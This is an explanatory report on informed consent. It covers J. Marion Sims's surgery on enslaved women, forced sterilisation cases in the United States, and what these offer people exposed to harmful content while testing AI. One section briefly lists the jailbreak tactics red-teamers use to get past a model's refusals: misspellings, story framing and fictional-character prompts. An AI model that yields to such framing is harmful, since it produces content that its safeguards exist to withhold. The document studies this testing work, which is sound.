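# Consent after Sims and forced sterilisation, and what it offers people exposed to harmful content in AI testing

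## What is informed consent, and who is exposed to harmful content in AI testing?

Informed consent is permission from a competent person who has heard and understood the relevant facts and is free to refuse. It became the governing rule of medicine only during the twentieth century. In the 1840s the Alabama surgeon J. Marion Sims performed experimental operations on enslaved women, and in the twentieth century doctors in the United States sterilised poor, minority and institutionalised women without valid consent. Detailed rules on consent to sterilisation followed in the 1970s.

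Companies that build AI models, which are programs that write text or make images on request, now pay people to find out what harmful content those models can produce. Harmful content means text, images or video likely to distress the viewer, such as depictions of abuse, violence, self-harm or hatred. Some of these people try to provoke it, while others rate and sort it or see it as participants in a study. This report compares them with Sims's patients because in both settings people with little power bear a risk so that others may benefit. Someone who sorts violent images all day, for example, does it so that a filter can spare other people from seeing them.

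An enslaved woman was legally another person's property, and the surgeon cut into her body. By contrast, people who test AI models mostly do it as paid work, can resign, and risk psychological injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the need for robust consent grows with the risk of an intervention, the privacy of the part of the body it touches, and the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. Experimental surgery on an enslaved woman ranks near the top on every count, and reading a vile paragraph at a desk ranks far lower, though not at zero. The second wrong is much smaller, but we can still ask whether norms that answered the first would help with it.

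### The parts of informed consent

Lists of the parts of informed consent vary a little. In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) recommend a list of seven, including a doctor's recommendation, which has no obvious counterpart outside a clinic. Six parts matter for the comparison with AI testing: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, authorisation and the right to withdraw.

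Competence is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. A man waking from a general anaesthetic cannot competently agree to sell his car, though he could have done so the day before. The UK Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009) explains that, under English law, practitioners must presume that an adult has this ability and may not treat an unwise choice alone as proof that the adult lacks it.

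Disclosure means telling a person, before they agree, what will happen, what it may do to them and what it is for. No one can pass on every fact, so the duty covers "material" risks, and what is material depends partly on the person being told. NSW Health's *Consent to Medical and Healthcare Treatment Manual*, written for the health service of New South Wales in Australia, gives the example of a hairdresser with a bad back who is bringing up three children alone. Surgery might ease the pain, but it carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of nerve damage that could take a year to heal. He has told his surgeon that he can cope with the pain and cannot take more than eight weeks off work. Although the risk is tiny, the surgeon must mention it because it might well lead this patient to refuse the operation.

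Disclosure does not guarantee understanding. A tenant who receives a lease in a language she cannot read has been given all the terms but doesn't know what they are. Medical research has a subtler version of this problem, called the "therapeutic misconception". People who join a trial tend to believe that it exists for their own medical good, so they overestimate its benefits and play down its risks.

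Consent is voluntary when a person can say yes or no without threat, deception or a penalty for refusing. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Informed Consent FAQs* gives the example of a researcher who promises psychology students extra credit for joining her study. She is unduly influencing them if the study is their only way to earn extra credit, but offering a comparable task that is not research removes most of the pressure.

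Authorisation is the part of informed consent that people most easily overlook. To authorise something, a person must give permission and know that they are doing so. A host who says nothing while a guest pockets his car keys has not lent the guest his car. Doctors have often missed this. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 per cent of US physicians, asked what informed consent meant, mentioned the patient's permission or agreement. Most seem to have thought it meant explaining things to the patient.

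Informed consent also includes the right to withdraw. For example, a dental patient can raise a hand to have the dentist stop drilling. Under the Department of Health's guide, patients can withdraw consent even during a procedure, unless stopping would put their life at risk.

A signature is fairly weak evidence that some of this took place. Beauchamp and Faden trace much of the confusion to the fact that "informed consent" has two meanings. In the first sense, a person intentionally authorises a proposal that they substantially understand, without being controlled by anyone else. In the second, informed consent is any approval that counts as effective under an institution's rules. A frightened patient who signs a form without reading it may satisfy the hospital's rules but authorise nothing in the first sense. Conversely, a thoughtful teenager may understand and authorise a treatment that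 only a parent can approve under the rules. NSW Health gives "mechanical signing" little value, and the Department of Health adds that a signature cannot make consent valid if it lacks voluntariness, capacity or adequate information. But a patient who knows what a blood pressure check is and holds out an arm has consented without signing anything.

Even genuine consent covers only what the person agreed to. The New South Wales manual describes a 35-year-old woman who consented to surgery for colon cancer. During the operation, the surgeon thought her ovaries and fallopian tubes looked abnormal. A gynaecologist came in and agreed, and the surgeon removed them, thinking it more convenient for her to have it done while she was already in theatre. She had consented only to the colon surgery, so the surgeon could face claims for trespass and negligence, even if the extra surgery seemed sensible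 to him. In the United States, the gynaecologists' professional body, ACOG, now requires in *Informed Consent and Shared Decision Making in Obstetrics and Gynecology* that the patient be free to ask questions and make "an intentional and voluntary choice".

### Agreeing to treatment, to research and to a job

A patient who agrees to treatment expects to benefit from it, and the doctor has a duty to look after her. A doctor who touches her without consent may be committing battery. If he gets her consent but doesn't mention a serious risk, and that risk then harms her, she may have a claim for negligence. Consent often involves little formality, and patients don't fill in a form for a routine blood test.

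Research aims to produce knowledge for other people to use, and its subjects may not benefit. Regulators therefore ask more of researchers than of doctors who do something equally intrusive as treatment. Under US rules, as HHS explains them, researchers must tell subjects what the study is for, how long it will last, what they will have to do, and what risks or discomforts are reasonably foreseeable. If the risk is more than minimal, researchers must also explain whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries. They must also tell subjects that they can refuse to take part, or stop at any time, without penalty. For long studies, HHS recommends paying subjects in instalments, because holding the money back until the end might keep someone in a study they want to leave. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on people before it starts,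 checks all this.

Research is subject to stricter rules than clinical care, though philosophers do not entirely agree that it should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many researchers care about their subjects' health, many clinicians care mainly about fees, and independent review makes some studies safer than ordinary care.

A worker's agreement to a job belongs to a third tradition, commerce, which requires much less for consent. Most commercial transactions carry no legal duty to disclose everything relevant or to check that the other side has understood it. People also usually cannot withdraw their agreement. Someone who has signed a contract to sell a car, for example, cannot cancel it because he has changed his mind. A worker can normally resign, but she may lose her livelihood, whereas a research subject who withdraws loses at most the rest of a fee.

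Employers have a duty to find and reduce hazards, and workers get this protection in place of detailed consent. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, link the duty to industrial-era labour movements and to public anger after disasters such as the 1911 Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire. In some ways it protects workers better than consent does, because it does not depend on them spotting the danger before they sign.

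The categories are harder to separate when an employer studies its own staff. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational health, warns that informed consent is easy to put aside where research overlaps with the day-to-day conduct of business. US Department of Energy guidance addresses this for workers in formal studies, saying they must not face coercion or reprisal for declining or withdrawing. AI testing has the same problem, since the same task may be a product check, a research project and part of someone's job.

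### Red-teamers, data labellers and evaluation participants

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI model produce harmful output so that developers can fix the fault. The name comes from US military exercises in which some personnel played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, divides an exercise into four stages: assemble a team and set objectives, attack the model, analyse the results, and act on them. People are exposed to harmful content mostly while attacking the model and analysing the results.

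A red-teamer's work is repetitive. She has a kind of harm to look for, such as encouragement of self-harm, and a character to play. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team may pose as a scammer or as an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The red-teamer types a prompt, the instruction a user gives the model, and reads the reply. If the model refuses, she tries again with a misspelt word, wraps the request in a story, or tells the model to answer as a fictional character. When the model produces something bad, she records it, judges how harmful it is and starts again.

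Red-teamers are in very different positions, and "people with little power" describes some of them much better than others. Ofcom reports that OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4 before release, for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks through an online platform, at $15 to $20 an hour. Over eight months it collected nearly 40,000 prompts from them, or roughly 120 each. Snap, the social media company, paid outside hackers for each vulnerability they found, so they earned nothing for an hour that produced no harmful image.

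Software now writes many of the attacks, but the people who review the output are still exposed to harmful content. The experiments in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) were simulations with no human participants, yet the researchers had to read the results, which included detailed stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. They warn that people who review automated red-teaming output face much the same exposure as people who do red-teaming by hand.

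Red-teaming resembles content moderation, the job of reviewing what users post and deciding whether it stays up. Both can mean hours of looking at dreadful material. But a moderator reviews what other people made, while a red-teamer prompts a model to produce the material, and to do that well she has to think like someone who wants it. Pendse and colleagues give the example of red-teamers who adopt the perspective and coded language of white supremacists to see whether a model will write racist content. They call this "interactional labor" and argue that it brings its own risk of moral injury, meaning lasting guilt or shame from doing or witnessing what violates one's own moral beliefs, even though the red-teamer knows she is talking to a machine.

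This also makes disclosure harder. A moderation company can show an applicant a sample of last month's queue, while a red-teamer's employer can name the topic but can't fully predict what she will see. That depends partly on her own ingenuity, and a more skilled red-teamer is likely to produce worse material.

Data labellers rate, sort or write the examples that an AI model or filter learns from. Ofcom describes one common task, in which the labeller compares two models' answers to the same request and picks the one that better fits a criterion such as the company's content policy. Other labellers tag single images or passages as violent or pornographic. In practice, labelling overlaps with red-teaming. *Organization Matters*, a 2025 interview study, found that red-teamers often had to label violent or disturbing outputs themselves, partly to supply training data for automated labelling tools.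 One interviewee said that managers had gradually moved women onto testing pornographic content until women were doing all of it.

Evaluation participants take part in a study of how an AI system behaves towards people or affects them. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people in South Korea who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on as academically inferior. They asked participants to get chatbots to produce the stereotypes they themselves faced. Each session paid $38 and lasted two to two and a half hours, with questionnaires on mood and self-esteem before and after and an interview at the end. The researchers warned in the recruitment notice of offensive content about applicants' educational background. They also screened applicants for symptoms of trauma,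 turned away seven, and gave those seven information about counselling.

These participants did the same work as red-teamers, but under a different form of agreement. Their pay works out at $15 to $19 an hour, close to what Anthropic's crowdworkers earned. Because Kim and colleagues were running a study on people, they included the warning and the screening in its design. Someone who does the same work under an ordinary commercial contract may get both if the company decides to provide them, but contract law seldom requires the company to explain the risks in full.

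## What did Sims do, and could the women he operated on consent?

A vesicovaginal fistula is a hole between the bladder and the vagina. In the nineteenth century it usually followed a labour that had gone on for days. When a baby's head gets stuck in the birth canal, it crushes the soft tissue against the mother's pelvic bones and cuts off the blood supply. The baby usually dies. Some days later the mother's dead tissue comes away, leaving a hole through which urine leaks constantly.

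In *On the Treatment of Vesico-Vaginal Fistula* (1852), Sims wrote that a woman with this injury had sores on her thighs, soaked clothes and bedding, and a smell "alike disgusting to herself and repulsive to others". The injury did not kill, but he thought some sufferers would prefer death. Anarcha, one of his first patients, also had a hole into the bowel, according to the Geoffrey Kaye Museum's *Anarcha, Betsey and Lucy*.

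Surgeons had tried to close these holes for decades and had nearly always failed. Henry Earle, a London surgeon, reported in 1829 that he had operated more than thirty times before he succeeded. So Sims's long run of failures did not by itself set him apart from other surgeons of his time.

### The operations in Montgomery

In the summer of 1845 Sims saw three enslaved women with fistulas, Anarcha, Betsey and Lucy, and told each he could do nothing, but he soon changed his mind. While treating another woman, who had fallen from a horse, he found that when she knelt with her head down, air rushed into her vagina and opened it. He put Lucy in the same position, held the tissue back with a bent pewter spoon, and could see the whole fistula, which meant he might be able to close it. He kept Lucy in Montgomery and wrote to the owners of the other two.

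Gunter (2017), a gynaecologist, finds Sims's next step the most damning in *Dr. Sims built a lab and experimented on enslaved women*. Gunter says surgeons normally "tip toe" into a new procedure because unexpected things go wrong. Sims instead spent three months making instruments and enlarging the hospital behind his house to hold twelve patients. He also searched the county for more women with fistulas and found six or seven. He then operated from about the start of 1846 until the summer of 1849.

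The women's ages and number are uncertain. RootsWeb, in an index of slaves and freedmen mentioned in Sims's autobiography, gives Anarcha's age as 17, Betsey's as 17 or 18 and Lucy's as about 18. Sims's memoirs name only three women. Gunter counts eleven, and *Honoring the enslaved African American foremothers of modern women's health* (2023), a survey of Black feminist work on the case, gives a figure of up to sixteen.

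Sims wrote in 1852 that he had operated on his first three cases "about forty times" without a perfect cure. ABOG's *Lucy, Anarcha, and Betsey*, a tribute from the American board that certifies gynaecologists, puts the number for Anarcha alone at 30. If both figures are roughly right, Lucy and Betsey had about ten operations between them. Sims promised to publish the individual case histories, which might have settled such questions, but he never did, according to *It cut out too often*, part of the source notes to a recent book about Anarcha.

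His 1852 paper describes the operation step by step. The patient knelt on a small table with her head and shoulders down, while two assistants pulled her buttocks apart and one of them held the speculum. Sims cut a strip of tissue from the rim of the hole so that raw edges would meet and heal together. Sometimes she bled so heavily that he had to stop for a while. Then he passed threads through both edges and drew them tight. The operation took up to an hour. Afterwards she lay in bed for about a fortnight with a catheter in her bladder, living on tea and crackers and taking opium at least twice a day, partly to keep her bowels from moving.

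Sims was also testing equipment on these women. He needed something to drain the bladder continuously while the wound healed, and he first tried a long piece of sponge on two patients. Mineral deposits built up on it and made removing it "painful, difficult, and even dangerous". Later he tried a large silver catheter, and the patient's tissue grew into its holes. When he pulled it out "by main force", shreds of membrane up to an inch long came with it.

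Lucy nearly died after her first operation. *…file past the hanging sheet…*, another part of the notes on Anarcha, points out that Sims told that story only decades later, in his autobiography. The 1852 paper leaves the story out, although the sponge it describes could well have caused a dangerous infection.

At first many local doctors came to help, and other white residents came to watch. After two or three years of failure the doctors stopped coming, so Sims trained the patients to assist at one another's operations. Cooper Owens (*Medical Bondage*, 2017) argues that historians have paid too little attention to this work. The women were skilled surgical nurses, and they also cooked, cleaned and grew vegetables for the Sims household. She writes that by the later 1840s they knew more about repairing fistulas than most American doctors. In 1849 Sims switched to silver wire stitches, and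 on about the thirtieth attempt he closed Anarcha's fistula.

### Operating without anaesthesia

The women were awake for all of this. Sims's defenders point out that anaesthesia was new, which is a good answer for the first operations, since Boston surgeons first demonstrated ether in public in October 1846, some months after he had begun. But he kept operating for more than two and a half years after that demonstration.

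For those later years, the defence has to rest on the fact that doctors still disagreed about whether ether was worth the risk. *J Marion Sims and the 'forgotten women of gynaecology'* (Wall, 2021) cites James Young Simpson, the Scottish doctor who introduced chloroform but did not think it essential for fistula surgery. Sims told the New York Academy of Medicine in 1857 that these operations were "not painful enough to justify the trouble". That is hard to reconcile with his paper of five years earlier, in which he wrote that putting the sponge in and taking it out always caused "very great pain".

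The evidence doesn't support some critics' further claim that, in fistula surgery, Sims gave white women the anaesthetic he had withheld from Black women. In 1849 he began treating a white woman for a fistula and operated on her three times without anaesthetic. By his own account he was still operating on fistulas without it in 1857, when nearly all his hospital patients were white.

*Surgical experimentation by John Marion Sims in the pre-anaesthetic era* (2020) argues that pain and consent are separate issues. In 1809 Jane Todd Crawford, a white woman in Kentucky, agreed to have a 22-pound ovarian tumour cut out on a kitchen table while fully awake. Ether would have spared Anarcha a great deal of pain, but she still could not have refused the surgery.

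### What Sims wrote about consent

Sims's 1852 paper does not mention consent. It describes his early cases as "given to me for the sake of experiment". In a fuller account published a few years later in a New York medical journal, he wrote that three owners had given him "three young healthy colored girls", and that he had agreed to perform "no operation without the full consent of the patients". He had also agreed to do nothing he judged would endanger their lives or make their injuries worse. He would pay for their keep, and the owners would let him have them until he was sure whether the condition was curable.

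The promise of consent was a term in a bargain between Sims and three slave owners. The women were not parties to it and could not have held him to it. Sims alone judged what was too dangerous and when to give up. Even if he kept his word, a woman could only refuse a particular operation. She could not choose another surgeon or go home to her family. Sims's claim is not necessarily false, but it is weak evidence, because he published it about five years after the operations had ended, when he was building a practice in New York and none of the women could contradict him.

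The law required only the owner's permission. We let parents consent to treatment for a small child because we expect them to act for the child's good. An owner's permission looks a little like this proxy consent, but an owner had his own reasons for agreeing. Sims told Anarcha's owner that her injury "unfits her for the duties required of a servant". Slaveholders also wanted enslaved women to bear children, because they would own the children. Cooper Owens describes how doctors examined women before a sale so that buyers could set a price.

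An enslaved woman and her owner might both want her fistula closed. But if, say, she wanted to stop after the tenth operation and he still wanted a healthy worker back, then under the bargain he and Sims would decide whether she stayed.

### Wanting a cure and being free to refuse

L. Lewis Wall, an obstetrician and anthropologist who has written widely on fistula, is Sims's most determined defender. In *The Damnatio Memoriae of J. Marion Sims*, Wall (2022) argues that a fistula would have dominated a woman's life "even more than her condition of servitude". He thinks modern critics have no idea how bad it was. He points to patients in Ethiopia who have travelled for weeks or months to reach a surgeon. He also describes a woman who travelled over a thousand miles around 1840 to see George Hayward, a surgeon in Boston. When Hayward told her that her case was almost hopeless, she replied that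 she would take any chance, however small. He operated six times and left her much better, though not completely cured.

This makes it very likely that Sims's patients wanted to be cured. But Hayward's patient chose her surgeon and could have gone home after any of the six operations. Anarcha could do neither, so even if she wanted a cure, she was not free to refuse the surgery.

A woman could want a cure without agreeing to every attempt at one. Sims expected to succeed within six months, but it took him about three and a half years. Agreeing to his first plan did not mean agreeing to thirty operations or to wearing an untested catheter. Each failure changed how likely a cure seemed, so the women needed a new chance to refuse after each one.

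Sims's paper is evidence against another of his defenders' arguments, that the women must have cooperated because no surgeon could do such delicate work on a struggling patient. In it he warns that a patient's sobbing, straining or "voluntary resistance" can push the lining of the bladder into the surgeon's way, and he explains how to hold it back with a metal rod or a sponge. He does not say which patients resisted, but he was writing about his practice in Alabama. Cooperation would not prove consent anyway, because enslaved people were made to cooperate. The same women cooked his family's meals, and that does not show they had agreed to be his servants.

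The best evidence in Sims's defence is a passage in his autobiography, where he recalled that after he became discouraged and stopped operating, the women were "clamorous" for him to try once more. Wall finds this entirely believable because he knows of modern patients who behave the same way. It may well be true, since by then the women had seen large holes shrink to tiny ones and knew how close they were to a cure. But their eagerness shows only that they would agree to more surgery. Whether Anarcha consented to the twentieth operation depends on what would have happened if she had refused, which nobody knows.

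Wall also replies that critics judge Sims by twenty-first-century values. What Sims did was lawful, and his colleagues accepted it. But the law required only the owner's permission, so the operations' legality doesn't show whether the women consented. Consent was also a familiar idea by the 1840s. Crawford had given hers decades earlier, Hayward had asked for his patient's, and Sims himself thought it worth telling his readers that he had "full consent".

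The critics sometimes go beyond the evidence too. In *The medical ethics of the 'father of gynaecology', Dr J Marion Sims*, Ojanuga (1993) wrote that the women "were not asked" whether they agreed to the surgery. Sims claimed that they were, and no surviving evidence can settle this. Cooper Owens writes that Sims's patients came to surgery "against their will", which also cannot be known. She acknowledges that most of what we have of enslaved people's words comes through those who held power over them, and no testimony from any of Sims's Alabama patients survives.

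Ojanuga, Cooper Owens and the writer Harriet Washington, who published a prize-winning history of medical experiments on Black Americans in 2006, all start from the fact that the women were property. Their main argument therefore does not depend on the women's testimony. Ojanuga writes that the women were "totally without any claims to decision making about their bodies". If that is right, asking them could not have been enough, because they had no right to refuse. The lack of testimony does not show that they were unwilling. But a surgeon who relies on consent has to be able to show that he had it, and we have only Sims's word that the women agreed.

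*The Legacy of James Marion Sims* (2024) raises an objection. If enslaved women could not consent, it seems to follow that no one should have tried to treat them, which would have left them to suffer. But few people object when doctors treat unconscious patients without consent. The patient's own good justifies this treatment, and the justification weakens as the doctor takes on other aims. Sims wanted to help these women, but he also wanted a repeatable operation that would make him famous. One can think that some of the surgery was better for them than going untreated and still deny that they consented to it.

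These women lacked voluntariness and the right to withdraw, two of the parts of consent set out earlier, and Sims could not have given them either by explaining more. They probably did not lack understanding, since by the end they had assisted at the operation many times and knew exactly what it involved.

### Sims's honours and the rules that came later

The operation made Sims famous. He moved to New York and helped found the Woman's Hospital in 1855, where his first patient was a poor Irish immigrant named Mary Smith. Cooper Owens records that Sims sold the Alabama hospital to Nathan Bozeman, a former assistant, who continued to treat and experiment on mainly enslaved patients there.

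Sims does not seem to have become more cautious about onlookers. In the 1870s the board of the Woman's Hospital limited his operations to fifteen spectators, and he resigned. *A Shameful Demand by a Hospital Board* (1875), an editorial in a medical journal, called the limit silly and unjust and expressed hope that no one in New York would take his place.

Sims became president of the American Medical Association, and when he died in 1883 an *Obituary* in the medical press called him "a triumphant, a noble man". In 1894 his admirers put up a statue of him in Bryant Park, New York. It was later moved to Central Park, opposite the New York Academy of Medicine. The inscription praised his "brilliant achievements" and did not mention the women he operated on.

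In the later twentieth century, feminist writers and historians of slavery began to challenge this picture. In 2017 the mayor of New York set up a commission to review the statue, and in April 2018 the city removed it. Cronin (2020) reports in *Anarcha, Betsey, Lucy, and the women whose names were not recorded* that it went to Green-Wood Cemetery in Brooklyn, where Sims is buried. A hospital, a foundation and two university professorships have dropped his name. Wall compares these removals to the Roman practice of erasing a disgraced man from public memory. He fears that they do nothing for the women, most of them poor, who live with fistulas today.

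None of the modern rules on consent grew directly out of what happened in Montgomery. Surgeons who read the 1852 paper could copy the speculum, the silver wire and the catheter, but it contained no procedure for asking a patient's permission. The abolition of slavery in 1865 ended the owner's power to give permission but created no duty to inform the patient. International codes for research on people date from 1947 onwards, nearly a century after Anarcha's last operation, and the federal rules on sterilisation date from 1978. Both were written in response to other abuses. The earliest modern critic on Wall's list published in 1976, so most of the public criticism of Sims came after doctors and lawmakers had begun to write such rules.

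## How were women sterilised without valid consent, and did the rules that followed work?

Sterilisation permanently prevents a person from having children. Surgeons usually sterilise women by tubal ligation, which means cutting, tying or sealing the tubes that carry eggs to the womb. In the early twentieth century many American doctors and politicians believed in eugenics, the idea that a country could improve its population by controlling who had children. According to *Forced sterilization of women as discrimination*, more than half of the states passed laws allowing doctors to sterilise people they considered unfit, including people with mental illness, disabilities or epilepsy. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, as a condition of her release. Justice Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination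 was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". According to Stern (2005), doctors performed more than 60,000 such operations in the United States, a third of them in California. *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* notes that the Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck*.

The eugenic laws did not claim to depend on the patient's consent. Hernandez (1976) reported in *Chicanas and the Issue of Involuntary Sterilization* that twenty-six states still had such laws in 1966. By then, many women wanted the operation as birth control. In 1971 the federal Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) began to pay for it as part of family planning for poor people. Congress required participation to be voluntary, so doctors who used this money needed the patient's agreement. In several of the worst cases that followed, doctors had obtained a signature without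 valid consent.

### Signatures without consent

In June 1973 a nurse in Montgomery, Alabama, the city where Sims had operated, took two Black sisters to a doctor's office. Minnie Lee Relf was 14 and Mary Alice was 12. Their parents were farmhands who had lost their work to machines, and the family had lived in a shack on the city rubbish dump until welfare officials found them a flat. A federally funded agency had been injecting the girls with Depo-Provera, a then-experimental contraceptive. Their mother, who could not read, put an "X" on a form she thought was for more injections. According to the Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health, staff then moved the girls to a hospital and escorted their mother home. Surgeons sterilised both girls the next morning. Nurses also came for their older sister Katie, who locked herself in her room.

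Mrs Relf had signed with an X to authorise an injection with temporary effects, so her mark was not consent to a permanent operation. Even if someone had explained the operation to her, she probably could not have agreed to it on her daughters' behalf, since neither girl had an illness that sterilisation would cure. Hernandez could find no clear reason for the agency's decision. Mary Alice had some kind of learning disability, but Minnie was in an ordinary seventh-grade class.

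Dorothy Waters, a Black woman on welfare in Aiken County, South Carolina, was pregnant with her fifth child when her doctor, Clovis Pierce, refused to treat her unless she agreed to be sterilised after the birth. She agreed, and nobody seems to have deceived her. Another patient, Mrs Virgil Walker, refused at first but gave in when Pierce threatened to have her taken off welfare. A third, Shirley Brown, refused the day after she gave birth, and the hospital discharged her. When Mrs Brown and Mrs Walker sued, Pierce testified that it was his policy to stop welfare mothers from having more children after their third or fourth pregnancy. Mrs Brown won five dollars in damages and Mrs Walker won nothing.

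These women could understand what they were agreeing to, but they were not free to refuse. Under federal law, no one already had to accept family planning to qualify for other help, but that did little to protect a woman who did not know it and whose doctor told her the opposite. Others besides Pierce used such threats. The Center for HIV Law and Policy describes immigrant, Native American and low-income women who were told that they could lose their benefits or their children, or be deported, if they refused.

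### What Judge Gesell meant by "voluntary"

The Relfs sued HEW, together with Mrs Waters, Mrs Walker and the National Welfare Rights Organization, which had 125,000 members. By then the department had responded to the scandal by writing rules on sterilisation, which it issued in February 1974. Competent adults had to sign a consent form. For a competent patient under 18, a committee also had to find that the operation was in the patient's interest. If a patient was mentally incompetent, a committee and a court both had to approve, but a "representative" could request the operation without the patient's agreement.

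Gesell (1974), in *Relf v. Weinberger*, blocked large parts of these rules. Congress had required family planning to be "voluntary" without defining the term, so he began with its ordinary meaning, an exercise of free will that rules out force and coercion. He added that when important human rights are at stake, the law also requires a person to have the information they need and the mental competence to appreciate it. Minors and mentally incompetent patients could not meet that standard for an irreversible operation. A representative's consent might satisfy state law, but it could not make the decision the patient's own. By the same reasoning, an owner's permission could not make the operations on Anarcha voluntary.

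The competence Gesell required depended on what the patient stood to lose. He accepted that many girls understood enough to use temporary contraceptives, which intrude far less on their rights than sterilisation does.

The plaintiffs wanted a hearing before every operation on a competent adult. Gesell thought that a signed form would usually be enough, but he found that HEW's form told patients only that they could withdraw their consent without losing benefits. This protected a woman who agreed and later changed her mind, but not a woman like Mrs Walker, whose doctor had threatened her benefits to make her agree. Gesell therefore ordered HEW to have staff tell patients, aloud and before asking for their consent, that they would not lose federal benefits if they refused. The same statement had to appear prominently at the top of the form.

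The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests, because Gesell based it on what Congress had written and left open whether Congress could pay for involuntary sterilisation. He had earlier held that four of the five individual plaintiffs could not sue over the new rules because doctors had already sterilised them. Katie Relf could sue because she had avoided sterilisation by locking her door. HEW appealed but then withdrew its rules and promised new ones. The appeal court found nothing left to argue about and sent the case back for dismissal, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Sterilization Abuse*.

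Gesell wrote in the judgment that federally funded programmes had been sterilising an estimated 100,000 to 150,000 low-income people a year. About 2,000 to 3,000 of them were under 21, and fewer than 300 were under 18. The estimate included everyone who had asked for the operation, though several later accounts, including *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care*, treat it as a count of forced sterilisations. Gesell said only that an "indefinite number" of poor people had been coerced. Demand for the operation was rising fast. The economist Rachel Fung finds that the yearly number of tubal sterilisations nationwide grew from about 100,000 in 1970 to more than 700,000 in 1980.

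### Consent in labour and in English

HEW's revised rules of April 1974 kept a ban on federally funded sterilisation of anyone under 21 or legally incompetent, and required doctors to wait at least 72 hours between consent and surgery. But a patient could still sign a consent form during labour, or sign one written in a language she could not read.

Both had been happening at the Los Angeles County medical centre, a public hospital that served poor patients. In 1975 women of Mexican origin brought a lawsuit, *Madrigal v. Quilligan*, against its doctors and against state and federal officials. Hernandez, one of their lawyers, summarised sworn statements from twelve women, ten of whom the hospital had sterilised. Dolores Madrigal had already turned down the operation when staff gave her the forms during labour. The forms were in English and she mainly spoke Spanish. She signed in severe pain,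 after someone told her the operation was easy to reverse. Jovita Rivera was groggy from the anaesthetic for a caesarean when a doctor told her to have her "tubes tied", saying her children were a burden on the government. She did not know what "tubes tied" meant.

Some of the women never agreed to be sterilised. Georgina Hernandez said two doctors asked her to agree to sterilisation at one in the morning, while she was in labour. They told her plainly that it was permanent, and she refused. They pressed her, saying a poor woman born in Mexico was unlikely to be able to bring up more children properly. She gave birth by caesarean a few hours later, and almost three weeks after that she learned they had also sterilised her. She had signed a form in English, believing it was for the caesarean. Maria Hurtado did not remember signing anything and found out she had been sterilised at a check-up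 six weeks after the birth.

Two of the statements describe nearly the same bargain with different outcomes. Maria Figueroa, worn down by repeated requests in the delivery room, said she would accept the operation if her baby was a boy. She had a girl, and the doctors sterilised her anyway. Blanca Duran made the same bargain with a nurse, but her doctor checked that she understood the form, and she told him about the condition. She then gave birth to her fifth daughter and was not sterilised, apparently because of that conversation.

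These are the women's allegations. The doctors denied coercing anyone, and the women lost the case. According to WSHU (2024), a public radio station, the judge blamed a breakdown in communication between Spanish-speaking patients and English-speaking doctors, and said that the women's "cultural background" had contributed to it. This might explain why he thought the doctors had acted in good faith, but it doesn't make the consent valid. If the two sides could not understand each other, the women did not understand what they needed to know, and whatever they signed was not informed consent. The judge treated the failure as mutual, although only the doctors had a duty to explain.

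In March 1975, three months before the women filed suit, California declared invalid any signature obtained during labour or while the patient was drugged. It also required instructions in English, Spanish, Cantonese or the patient's own language. Hernandez thought these changes had limited doctors' discretion "technically, but not effectively", because no one was making hospitals obey them. Manian (2018), in *The Story of Madrigal v. Quilligan*, credits the ten women with prompting the state to strengthen its rules, even though they lost in court.

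### The audit of the Indian Health Service

The Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides medical care to Native Americans, was part of HEW and should have found the 1974 rules easy to follow. A senator asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, to check whether it had followed them. GAO's *Investigation of Allegations Concerning Indian Health Service* (1976) covered four of the service's regions, where records showed 3,406 sterilisations of women between mid-1972 and mid-1976. Doctors under contract to the service performed 1,024 of them.

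The auditors examined the consent forms for 113 voluntary sterilisations from the middle of 1975. None fully complied with the rules. In 91 cases staff had used a form designed for medically necessary operations. It lacked the statement about benefits that Gesell had ordered and did not show that anyone had explained the operation aloud. Twelve patients had signed a better form, but staff had either left out the required summary of what they had told the patient or written too little to be useful. When the service asked its regional offices about this form, the most common complaint was that the summary took too long to write. In 13 cases the surgeon had operated less than 72 hours after the patient signed.

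The service identified 36 sterilisations that broke the ban on sterilising anyone under 21 or mentally incompetent. Thirteen took place after officials had sent out the new rules. All but one of the 36 patients were at least 18, and officials said that many doctors had thought the age limit was the ordinary age of majority in their state. Others did not realise that the ban still applied when a patient had a medical reason to avoid pregnancy. Contract doctors did not have to follow the rules. HEW itself had not done everything Gesell ordered. The auditors noticed that its rules still let staff give the warning about benefits only in writing if they used the longer of two approved forms. A written warning would not have helped a patient who, like Mrs Relf, could not read.

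People often overstate what this audit found. The National Library of Medicine's *Government admits unauthorized sterilization of Indian Women* states that the service sterilised all 3,406 women without their permission, but GAO did not find that. The 3,406 included operations to treat disease, and the auditors found a signed form in every file they examined. However, the audit does not clear the service, because the auditors interviewed no patients. They justified this with a study showing that patients' memories of what doctors had told them were unreliable after four to six months. That is a poor reason not to ask women whether they had wanted the operation or been threatened, which they would be unlikely to forget. A Choctaw and Cherokee doctor who made her own inquiries concluded that one in four Native American women had been sterilised without consent. The audit can neither confirm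 nor refute that figure, because it could detect little beyond whether a form had been signed.

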